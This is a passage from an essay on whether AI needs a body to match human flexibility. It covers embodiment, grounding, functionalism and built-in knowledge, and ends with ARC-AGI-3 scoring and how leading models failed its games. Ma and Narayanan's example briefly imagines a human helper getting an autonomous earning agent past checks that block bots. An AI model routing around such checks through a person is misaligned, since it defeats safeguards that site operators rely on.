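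Dreyfus also applied the argument to systems that learn. Any two situations resemble each other in countless ways, so a learner needs some way to choose which resemblances matter. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, take from him the idea that an agent's goals and needs do this filtering. A language model gets a filter second-hand, from people whose bodies and needs affected what they wrote, and from developers who reward useful answers. That filter has gaps, and a body might help fill them, especially where they involve things people never bother to write down. But Dreyfus's case against explicit rules leaves open other ways of learning what is relevant. It comes closest to showing that a machine would need a body to find the same things relevant as people do.

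### Where words get their meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. A computer that relates symbols only to other symbols seems to be in the same position. Harnad concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from an ability to identify things through the senses. Other words can then be learned from descriptions, as when a child who can recognise horses and stripes is told what a zebra is.

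The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience through metaphor. We say that prices rise, perhaps because a pile gets taller as we add to it, and we talk of grasping an idea or giving someone a warm welcome. If they are right, a machine that had never lifted anything might have trouble understanding what a heavy responsibility is. Mitchell cites such metaphors in support of embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on the body as well as the brain. She also cites evidence that the brain structures for thinking have extensive links to those for sensing and moving.

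This evidence is all about people. Even if human concepts come from human bodies, a machine could learn from text that prices climb, peak and tumble, and draw the right conclusions about them. Turney's search-engine program picked up associations in much the same way. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, wrote about colours.

Harnad's argument is harder to answer, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It gives a reason to connect a machine to the world, and a body is one convenient way to do that. A camera or a weather station can also provide some grounding, so the researchers Ma and Narayanan can accept the need for grounding while denying that it takes a body. Lakoff and Johnson's theory might mean that a machine needs a human-like body to have concepts just like ours, but it could think flexibly with somewhat different ones.

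### Perceiving by acting

In 1991 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that intelligent behaviour does not need a central model of the world. Many robots of the time built a description of a scene and planned a route before moving, and the scene could change in the meantime. Brooks built robots in layers, each with its own short path from sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from bumping into things, the next made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", so the robot checked the room itself rather than a description of it.

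Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and sense its surroundings well. Life took billions of years to produce such animals, whereas human reasoning appeared only very recently.

The enactive view, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced in the same year, holds that perceiving is a skilled activity. In Rafiee and Sutton's account of this view, a perceiver has mastered how its movements change what it senses. If you move your eyes to the left, the scene shifts to the right. If you turn your head, the timing and loudness of a sound change at each ear, which lets you locate it.

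Rafiee and Sutton borrow an example to show why this matters for coping with the unexpected. A system that has observed a lot of traffic may accurately predict the sequence of the lights. But when a light gets stuck, the system has no way to work out what to do, because it has learned only what usually comes next. Someone who had dealt with traffic lights might press the button at the crossing, look for the fault or stop the cars.

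Observation alone often can't show what causes what. Two clocks may always strike together whether or not one drives the other, and stopping one can help show which is the case. But this kind of intervention can also happen in software. Pengi, which Rafiee and Sutton cite as early evidence that closely linked perception and action can produce competent behaviour, played a video game. They also see similarities between the enactive view and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. Such programs often learn in simulators.

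Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that a machine may learn about causes faster if it chooses what to look at, but that a machine that only receives data could learn the same things from enough of the right observations. They see no reason in principle why moving through space should teach a system more than other kinds of action, such as using language.

Doing without internal models also limits a robot. If it responds only to what is in front of it, it can't work out in the shop, as a person can, whether a sofa will go up the stairs at home. This sort of prediction is most valuable when trying something out would be expensive or dangerous. Nobody has reached human flexibility by adding more layers to robots like Brooks's. His own recent doubts about humanoid robots concern what their hands can feel.

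Acting and seeing the results therefore helps greatly in coping with change, and may be necessary for discovering causes that nobody has recorded. The arguments don't show that the acting requires a physical body, except when the task itself is physical. Many enactivists would add that perception serves an organism that has to keep itself alive, but that claim needs its own argument.

### Having something at stake

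The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that good decisions depend on feelings, which he ties to the brain's monitoring of the body. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes offering two appointment dates to a patient with damage to the front of the brain. For nearly half an hour, the patient listed reasons for and against each date, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once. He could reason well, but he had no sense that he was taking too long over a minor choice.

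Damasio has since applied this interest in the body to AI, in a co-written paper published in *Neuron* in April 2026. In an earlier version, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring one's own state and keeping it stable. They say AI researchers have concentrated on the first and neglected the second, which they consider necessary for human-level generalisation. They argue that signals from inside the body differ from other data because survival depends on them. You can be wrong about the colour of a passing car without coming to harm, but your blood sugar has to stay within a narrow range.

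McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports for the University of Southern California that the researchers expect a machine with a stronger sense of its internal state to withhold an answer or look for more information when it is unsure, rather than guess.

Their evidence that current models need this is weaker. People easily recognise a human figure from a few dots that mark its position, but one model identified a slightly rotated version as a constellation. Kadambi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with such figures than Gemini 2.0, although rotating them could still cause errors. The newer model improved without having a body, and the researchers expect more training and better designs to overcome such failures.

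Damasio's patient had a living body but, according to Damasio, could not use its signals to make decisions. His case therefore supports the claim that flexible thought needs something that does the job of those signals, and a machine might have that without a metabolism. A delivery robot that abandoned a detour when its battery ran low would have a crude version.

Kadambi and colleagues accept this. According to McNulty, they don't ask anyone to replicate human neurobiology, only to better simulate the role internal states play in human reasoning. Their claim is therefore about functional organisation rather than living tissue. They also say that nobody has yet built internal embodiment, in the biological sense, into this kind of model, so the idea that it would make a model more flexible is still a guess.

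### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm, with or without a robot body, can have general intelligence, because only organisms can find truly new uses for things.

Roli and colleagues begin with the premise that general intelligence requires an ability to notice and exploit new affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step offers a way up, and a locked door keeps you out. Their main example is a makeshift repair, in which somebody plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and secures it with duct tape. A cook who finishes dinner on a camping stove is improvising in a similar way. The premise that general intelligence requires this ability is hard to dispute.

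The second premise is that nobody can list an object's possible uses in advance. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can deduce these uses from one another either, since a paperweight only has to be heavy but cracking a coconut takes a hard corner.

This is plausible too, but a machine doesn't need a list to find a use. A calculator works out each sum when somebody asks, without storing a list of every possible sum. Similarly, a program that represented the engine block by its weight, shape and hardness might work out that the block would crack a coconut, even if nobody had entered that use.

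Roli and colleagues answer this with their third premise, that an algorithm can only deduce what follows from the categories and rules it starts with. They compare it to a child with Lego bricks, who can build an enormous number of things, but only those the bricks allow. With sticky tape and a cutter, the child is no longer limited to the ways the bricks were made to fit together. They grant that a program could discover the coconut trick if it already had the right properties and rules. So they must be claiming that some useful property will always lie outside what the program started with.

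The argument depends most heavily on this premise, which is doubtful. A computer follows a fixed rule at every step, but that doesn't mean its program already contained everything it finds out. A program can make a guess, test it with a robot arm and keep what works, using results that come from the world.

Neural networks also develop categories that nobody has written down. Roli and colleagues reply that the training set-up still limits these categories implicitly, and that designers choose what counts as success. But evolution set limits on human senses and drives, and nobody concludes from this that people can't discover anything new. To distinguish people from machines, Roli and colleagues would need to show that organisms escape their starting limits in a way no program could. They offer examples, including crows that solve puzzles in several steps, and liken their argument to Gödel's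 incompleteness proof in mathematics, but they don't provide a comparable proof about organisms.

Roli and colleagues argue that a robot body doesn't help. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and its only tool is an engine block. It might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, or push it and register that it has moved to the left. They ask how the robot could determine that the first fact is useful and the second isn't, when nothing indicates that it is getting closer to its goal. This is a real difficulty for a robot that learns only by moving at random. A robot with a world model, an internal representation that predicts what its actions will do, could compare possible actions before trying them. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) treats comprehensive models of affordances as world models of this kind, and argues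 that agents must learn their affordances for themselves.

The fourth premise is that affordances exist only for something that has goals, and that only organisms have goals. An organism makes and repairs itself, and each part depends on the whole for its existence, so some things are good or bad for it. Roli and colleagues say that nothing matters to an algorithm, whose outputs depend entirely on its inputs and never on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model has plenty of such history in the connection strengths it acquired in training and in the text it is working from. That answers the point about history but doesn't show that a language model maintains itself as an organism does.

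A better reply is that one can pursue goals set by others. A plumber mending a stranger's ceiling doesn't need a personal stake in it to see that a cork would fit the hole. The plumber presumably wants to be paid, but the choice of a cork depends on the task, not on the wish for money. The same is true of a robot told to open a coconut. The fourth premise therefore matters more for choosing one's own goals than for coping with tasks that others set.

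Current models are not very good at finding unusual uses for objects. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models about 14,000 household problems, with a description of every available object and its parts. On average, the models chose the intended object 51 per cent of the time, but chose both the intended object and the right part only 19 per cent of the time. They did worse when the intended use was rarer.

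The test can't settle the argument. GPT-5.2, one of the ten models tested, also wrote the list of about 157,000 uses from which the researchers drew the answers, so a model could lose marks for a good idea that wasn't the expected one. The main results also include no scores for people. Roli and colleagues could object that a use already on a list isn't new. But an algorithm produced that list, including the idea of using a full vacuum cleaner bag as a cushion, though it may have recombined ideas from human text.

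Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing. They admit that their argument might then have no practical importance, but reply that their account of organisms explains more. That may be a good reason for a biologist to prefer it, but a machine that copes with unfamiliar tasks as well as people do has matched human flexibility, whether or not it is an agent in this biological sense.

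If the argument worked, it would show that flexibility requires living organisation, though perhaps not a human brain or body, since Roli and colleagues suggest that robots built from living cells might escape the limits of algorithms. As it stands, the argument supports at most the claim that having goals of one's own requires life. Jaeger has continued to defend the broader view. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026), he discussed the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

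### Which bodies would count

Others who hold that intelligence needs a body don't require the body to be alive. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. They define an embodied system as one that senses and acts on its surroundings and keeps its identity over time, whether it is physical, biological or simulated. A character in a sufficiently rich video game could qualify, so even if they are right, a flexible machine wouldn't need a physical body.

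Fellous and colleagues' main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But those agents are also all made of cells and descended from other animals, and they don't treat those features as necessary. Bakshi (2026) warns in *What General Intelligence Requires* that because human intelligence is the only general intelligence available to study, it is easy to mistake features it happens to have for features any general intelligence must have. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that embodiment may turn "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, into "actual" general intelligence. That would be a difference in flexibility only if the two differ in what they can do.

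Beaulieu and Kriegman object that merely having a body is worth little. A phone can flash warnings as its battery runs down, but like the warehouse robot, it isn't harmed when the power runs out. They think the same is true of most robots. Engineers decide in advance what a robot can sense and do, whereas a living body helps build and maintain itself, and its species can develop new abilities to sense and act over time. By this standard, they say, a program that never moves through space could in principle be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

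Beaulieu and Kriegman argue convincingly that connecting a language model to a robot wouldn't by itself give it what living things have, but it is less clear that only life can provide it. They cite work by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask on metal circuits that grow. A component could become sensitive to something nobody had designed it to detect, such as vibration, if it got energy for further growth only when the new sensitivity proved useful. They contrast this with an image classifier, which will never develop a sense of temperature, even if one would help it classify images. But people never developed a sense of radioactivity either, and they built Geiger counters to detect it.

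## The argument that the right organisation is enough

A Geiger counter and a nerve have almost nothing in common physically, yet either can warn somebody of danger. Many philosophers and AI researchers think flexible thought is similar because it depends on how the parts of a system work together, not on what they are made of. They agree that a machine could do without biology, but disagree about how much of the human mind's design it would need. Some think it would need counterparts of the main human abilities, such as a grasp of cause and effect. Others would build in little more than a general way of learning and let the machine's organisation develop from there.

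### Pain in people and octopuses

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be one state of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that he was answering philosophers who identified every kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. If they were right, people, birds, reptiles and octopuses would all be in the same physical and chemical state whenever they were in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false, given how much their brains differ. The theory was meant to cover every kind of mental state, so one counterexample would refute it.

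Functionalism, the view that Putnam's argument supported, defines a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to crying out, nursing the damaged part and wanting relief. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor noted in 1972 that we classify many ordinary things this way. One mousetrap may kill the mouse with a spring and another may shut it in a box, but both are mousetraps because they catch mice.

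The argument makes it plausible that a mental ability could run on something other than neurons, but it doesn't show how many other kinds of system would work. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) and Lawrence Shapiro (2000) among the critics who doubt that multiple realisability is as widespread as philosophers assumed. Bechtel and Mundale objected that philosophers describe mental states coarsely but brains in fine detail. If "pain" is broad enough to cover both a person and an octopus, an equally broad description of their brains might cover both too. Neuroscientists rely on such similarities when they study monkeys to learn about people.

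In Shapiro's example, steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design remove corks in the same way, because both metals just provide stiffness. A waiter's corkscrew with one lever and a winged corkscrew with two work differently. By this standard, a silicon copy of a brain would be like the aluminium corkscrew, the same design in a different material. It would show that a flexible mind doesn't need neurons, but not that a different design would work. There may be only a few workable designs, even if we can imagine hundreds.

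In 1988 Putnam extended his argument from materials to organisation. He argued that two systems could share a mental state without sharing a computational state, which would make the human way of organising a mind optional too. But this is again a claim about what is possible, so Shapiro's objection applies to it as well. One real case is the crow, whose brain is arranged quite differently from an ape's but which seems to solve problems about as well as a chimpanzee, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025).

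### Aeroplanes and birds

People who expect a flexible machine to be unlike a person often point to aeroplanes. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others "stopped imitating birds" and began using wind tunnels and learning about aerodynamics. French used the same contrast in his seagull test to show that a test can be too narrow.

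An aeroplane has no feathers and doesn't flap, but it does have wings, which hold it up by pushing air downwards, as a gliding gull's do. The comparison therefore doesn't show which features of the human mind a machine would need, as an aeroplane needs wings, and which it could do without, like feathers. An aeroplane also flies faster and further than a gull but can't land on a fence post. Similarly, a machine may need to copy more from humans to match the whole range of their flexibility than to beat them at a few things.

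### What people know before they start

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that a machine that learns as people do would need a basic understanding of physical objects and of people's goals. It would also build causal models, which represent what makes things happen, compose new ideas from familiar parts, and use what it had learned on earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

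They used Frostbite, a video game from 1983, to show what machines lacked. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding hazards such as bears. A neural network called DQN learned the game from the pixels and the score over 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play. It reached less than a tenth of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. By 2016 an improved version had reached 96 per cent of the gamer's score. But after two hours of play, another had reached less than 3.5 per cent, compared with about 1.5 per cent for random moves. Two of them watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional after no more than 20 minutes of practice.

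People can also change their goal. Someone who has learned Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would have needed retraining because it had learned how much future score to expect from each action, and those estimates are no use when the aim is to lose. A player with a model of the game knows what each action does and can use that knowledge to plan for a new goal.

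Lake and colleagues make a similar argument about understanding people. Suppose someone walks towards a box and another person blocks the way. A program might have a rule that blocking people is unkind, but it would need an exception for when the box contains something dangerous, and another for when the walker knows about the danger and wants to go ahead. Dreyfus thought that having a body avoids this kind of regress. Lake and colleagues propose instead that the program represent what each person wants and believes, and use that to work out whether the blocker is helping. The program then needs fewer rules, but it still has to find the beliefs that matter.

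One objection is that the gamer had years of experience of games and of the world, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agree, and say that people succeed because they never start from scratch. They don't take a position on how much of this knowledge is innate. By the age of two months, babies expect objects to persist and not to pass through each other, but the argument only requires that people have such knowledge before they learn a game.

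That leaves open whether a machine could get the same knowledge from enough training. In 2016, Lake and colleagues thought this was worth trying but doubted it was realistic. Evolution varied the brain's structure over millions of years, whereas ordinary training only adjusts connection strengths within a structure researchers have chosen. Their doubt looks weaker now that a language model can take on a new goal from a single sentence, although training one takes far more text than any child hears. They also called it "perfectly reasonable" to develop AI without drawing on human cognition, so they weren't claiming that flexibility requires humanlike cognition.

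The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue more strongly for building knowledge in. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, they recommend starting with frameworks for time, space, causality, physical objects and people. They also want machines to keep track of individual things as well as general categories, just as you know both what cars are like and that your own has a dent. Some of their evidence is out of date. BERT, a language model from 2018, couldn't reliably say how many trophies there are if you put two on a table and add another, but newer models can. But they claimed only that learning from a blank slate is harder than it needs to be, and they accept that machines don't have to replicate the human mind.

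Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design organised around a world model in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module perceives the current situation and another suggests a series of actions. The world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores how bad they would be. The machine then revises its plan to lower the predicted cost. To keep this manageable, the world model predicts a summary of the future rather than every detail. A self-driving car, for example, could predict where another car will be without predicting how each leaf by the road will move.

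LeCun compared most of these modules to parts of the mammalian brain, so his design divides the work somewhat as the brain does. But its world model would learn most of its contents, whereas Marcus and Davis would build more of them in from the start. The paper was a proposal and reported no machine built to the full design, so it isn't yet evidence that such a machine would match human flexibility.

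### Reusable parts in the monkey brain

There is direct evidence that brains reuse parts of one task in another. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues at Princeton University trained two macaques to classify coloured blobs by looking towards one of four corners of a screen (*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, 2025). The blobs varied in shape between a "bunny" and a "tee", and in colour between red and green. In a shape task, the monkeys looked to the upper left for a bunny and the lower right for a tee. One colour task used the same two corners, and a second used the other two. A brain could therefore perform the first colour task by combining the colour judgement from the second with the eye movements from the shape task.

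Once a monkey was getting at least 70 per cent right, the task changed without warning, much as in card sorting. The pair of corners always changed too, which gave the monkeys a clue. In the colour task with its own corners, they were right 85 per cent of the time by the 15th trial. They took longer when the colour task shared its corners with the shape task, because they had to work out which feature mattered. In that colour task, their accuracy rose from 62 per cent at the 15th trial to 77 per cent at the 75th.

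The researchers recorded the activity of neurons in five brain regions, including 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in planning and control. They trained a program on the activity from one colour task to tell whether the monkey was seeing red or green. The program also worked in the other colour task, even though the monkey was answering with different eye movements. A program trained to recognise eye movements in the shape task also worked in the colour task that used the same corners. As the monkeys discovered that colour now mattered, the colour signal in the prefrontal cortex grew stronger and the shape signal faded.

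The shared colour signal was weaker or absent in the other regions. Tim Buschman, the study's senior author, told SciTechDaily that the brain builds new tasks by snapping together "cognitive Legos", while AI models struggle to learn many different tasks. The experiment supports his claim about the brain better than his claim about AI, since it didn't test any AI models. But even the claim about the brain goes a little further than the results, because the monkeys had practised for months and were recognising which familiar task they were doing, not learning a new one.

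Studies of people partly fill this gap. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments in which people could correctly follow instructions for a new combination of stimuli, rules and responses on their first attempt. Programs trained on brain scans from familiar tasks could recognise the same components in scans from the new tasks.

Artificial networks can also develop reusable parts. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes a single network that learned 15 simple tasks, such as remembering a direction and then responding in the same or the opposite direction. The network used the same patterns of activity wherever tasks had a step in common. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared patterns between tasks, which suggests that sharing isn't just a way to save space in a small network. The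 patterns emerged in training, so reusable parts may be important for flexibility without engineers having to design them.

### Leaving the design to learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks engineers should build in as little as possible. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computing power work best in the end. Researchers often do better at first by adding their own knowledge of a subject. But if the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and a method that can use the extra power overtakes one that can't. His example is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess.

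Sutton also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and, in a passage that *The bitter lesson of AI research* quotes, says we should stop looking for simple ways to think about things like space, objects and other agents. He thinks developers should build in only the methods for discovering such things. This rejects much of what Marcus and Davis want to build in from the start. But it doesn't mean a machine should learn only from text, and Sutton's later work with Rafiee stresses learning through action.

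The historical record is better evidence about how to achieve high skill than about how to achieve flexibility. Deep Blue, for example, couldn't learn another game. The two sides can also describe the same success differently. Marcus and Davis cite AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a success for combining several techniques, including neural networks and search. Sutton could reply that learning and search are both general methods. No learner is completely general, because somebody still chooses its structure, training data and what counts as success.

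A more relevant test is whether an ordinary network can learn to recombine what it knows. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack people's systematic ability to do this. A child who learns what "skip" means can understand "skip backwards" without a separate lesson. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this ability with a made-up language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles. "Kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it, so if "lug" means a blue circle, "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle and then a red one. After seeing 14 examples, 25 people gave exactly the right answer to new instructions 80.7 per cent of the time.

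The network was a small transformer, the standard design behind language models, with no component built specifically to handle rules. Lake (who also led the Frostbite paper) and Marco Baroni trained it on 100,000 short exercises, each with its own made-up language. Memorising what a word meant in one exercise didn't help in the next, so the network had to learn how to infer meanings from examples. They then fixed its connection strengths and tested it on the language people had seen, which hadn't been in its training. It answered correctly 82.4 per cent of the time.

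The special training made a large difference. In a separate test, networks saw the command "jump" only by itself and then had to follow longer commands that included it. An ordinary transformer got 99 per cent of these wrong, but one trained with a similar method got 0.2 per cent wrong.

Lake and Baroni's result is strong evidence against the claim that a standard network can't recombine ideas systematically. It is weaker evidence that general learning is enough, because they designed the exercises to teach this skill. They also put human-like mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate people made them, so the network's similar mistakes are not very surprising. On other tests, the network got every answer wrong when it had to produce longer outputs than in training or handle certain new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new exercise resembles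 the training exercises, even if the question itself is new. People have limits too, but a machine that matched human flexibility would have to cope with less familiar changes than these.

The psychologist and AI researcher Andrew Lampinen agrees that inflexibility often comes from how researchers train networks. *Flexibility in Neural Network Models* describes an experiment in which a network learned to follow instructions such as "get the red horse". One version walked to the object in a simulated environment, and another chose between two objects in a picture. When asked for combinations they hadn't seen, such as a purple horse, the walking version made no mistakes, while the picture version did better than chance but far from perfectly. Lampinen thinks the walking version may have done better because it saw each object in more ways and had longer to decide. In this case, a simulated body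 and surroundings seem to have helped a general learner find a more flexible solution.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) would not count that simulated body as a body, because *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* defines embodiment as being present in physical space. They argue that a purely digital agent could be intelligent if its symbols were consistently connected to something outside them. This is their answer to Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and they leave open whether text alone could provide such a connection.

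Ma and Narayanan say that an agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what it will perceive, understands causality and learns from experience. Motivation requires the agent to rank some states of the world above others, so its goals need grounding. An agent that sells software online, for example, could rank states by how much money comes in. They see survival as just one very difficult, long-lasting goal, which a sufficiently demanding digital goal could replace. They think prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.

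For causality, they require a loop of sensing and acting, which a digital agent can have. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and get more of the good ones. They point to reinforcement learning programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error without a body. They conclude that if an agent can have all four properties without a body, it can be intelligent without one.

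The weakest step is from having the four properties to being intelligent. A program in a simple computer maze could have a goal, predict where each move will take it, discover by trying that a switch opens a door, and find the exit faster each time. It would have all four properties to some degree and still be able to do nothing but mazes. Ma and Narayanan could say that it doesn't have enough of them, but then they would need to show that a bodiless agent can have enough, not just some of each.

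They support their definition by arguing that the four properties satisfy five established definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's. But Chollet's definition depends on how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. Two agents could both learn from experience even if one needed ten attempts and the other ten million. They don't say which of these a digital agent would be like.

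Their definition also makes the task easier by judging an agent in its own environment. They accept that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but say that an agent living in a digital world doesn't need any. That's a reasonable view of intelligence in general, but matching human flexibility is a more demanding standard, because the same person can debug a program and get a sofa up an awkward staircase.

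Ma and Narayanan illustrate their argument with a language model that earns money on the internet. It writes code to sell, compares how much different kinds of work earn and tries new ones. A cooperative human transfers money for it and gets it past checks that block bots. They specify that the agent must supply all the ideas and that the human only follows instructions. For tasks like these, the helper adds little to the thinking. But if the agent asked its helper to mend a leaking ceiling, the helper would feel whether the cork fitted and adjust their grip when it slipped. The agent would then be relying on some of the helper's flexibility as well as their hands. Human managers do the same, so needing help doesn't make the agent unintelligent, but its success wouldn't show that it could do the whole job.

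They concede that AI will probably become intelligent with a body first, because complex and consistent environments are so hard to simulate. They are therefore claiming that intelligence without a body is possible, not that it is the easiest route. They may concede too much for digital work, since the agent they imagine uses the real internet, which nobody has to simulate. The concession is more convincing for physical skills. Ma and Narayanan say that a machine could in theory learn physical intuition from enough images and sound, but that the sensory experience of a body may be the only practical way to get it.

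## How bodiless systems handle tasks they were not prepared for

ARC-AGI-3 tests how bodiless systems cope with unfamiliar tasks. It is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions, so players have to discover by playing what the keys do, what the rules are and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released the games in March 2026. The leading language models all scored below 1 per cent at the time, but by November one had scored 100 per cent.

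### Games without instructions

Each game described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, which people see on a screen and language models receive as text. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the right angle and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner, but no text explains this. Models are told only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win and that their whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

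The designers wanted players to need only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic moves. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

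The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps 110 private. Most of the rules in the private games don't appear in the public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, and it calls these 55 semi-private because the models' providers could in principle see them during testing.

A player in the ARC-AGI-3 games is in much the same position as Roli and colleagues' robot with the coconut and the engine block. The games give no points along the way, and the player also has to work out the goal.

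### Counting moves

A player scores well by finishing levels in few moves. For each level, the foundation finds the median number of moves among people who completed it on their first attempt, divides that by the number the model took, and squares the result. If the median person needed 20 moves and the model needed 40, the model scores (20/40)², or 25 per cent. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for blind trial and error. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median number of moves, so a completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4 per cent.

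Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A score of 25 per cent on the last level adds 8.3 percentage points to the score for the game, while the same score on the first level adds 1.7. A game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a model that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67 per cent. The final score is the average over all the games.

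The foundation at first compared models with the second-best person on each level and capped the level's score at 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why it changed both rules. In at least one game, an early choice could rule out the shortest route, so one lucky player could set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting. The cap also meant that someone who easily beat the standard on every level but one would still score below 100 per cent. The standard is now the median, and the cap is 115 per cent. The text and the equation in *ARC-AGI-3* differ slightly on the cap, since the equation limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132 per cent. Either way, no game can score more than 100. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

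A score of 100 per cent is much better than an ordinary person would get. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. On the public games, 145 of people's 342 attempts were successful, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished one of these games, but only two out of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

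### How the early models failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four models tested, at 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of these two models playing the public games and found that they kept making the same kinds of mistake.

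Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these findings to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted moves testing ideas from Breakout. This fits Dreyfus's point that a learner has to choose which resemblances matter.

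Sometimes a model won a level without learning why. Opus solved the first level of one game in 37 moves on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level could be solved by acting on it. The next level required the player to push things and match shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them. The first of seven levels carries only 1/28 of the weight, so Opus scored 2 per cent on that game.

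Opus tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but never settled on it. In a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is a little less direct, because its reasoning was hidden in the normal test and the foundation had to run it in a special mode that prompted it for more explanation.

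The models couldn't turn a few observations into a plan, which is a failure of flexibility in the ordinary sense. But the software around them also caused them to lose earlier information.

### What a player is allowed to remember

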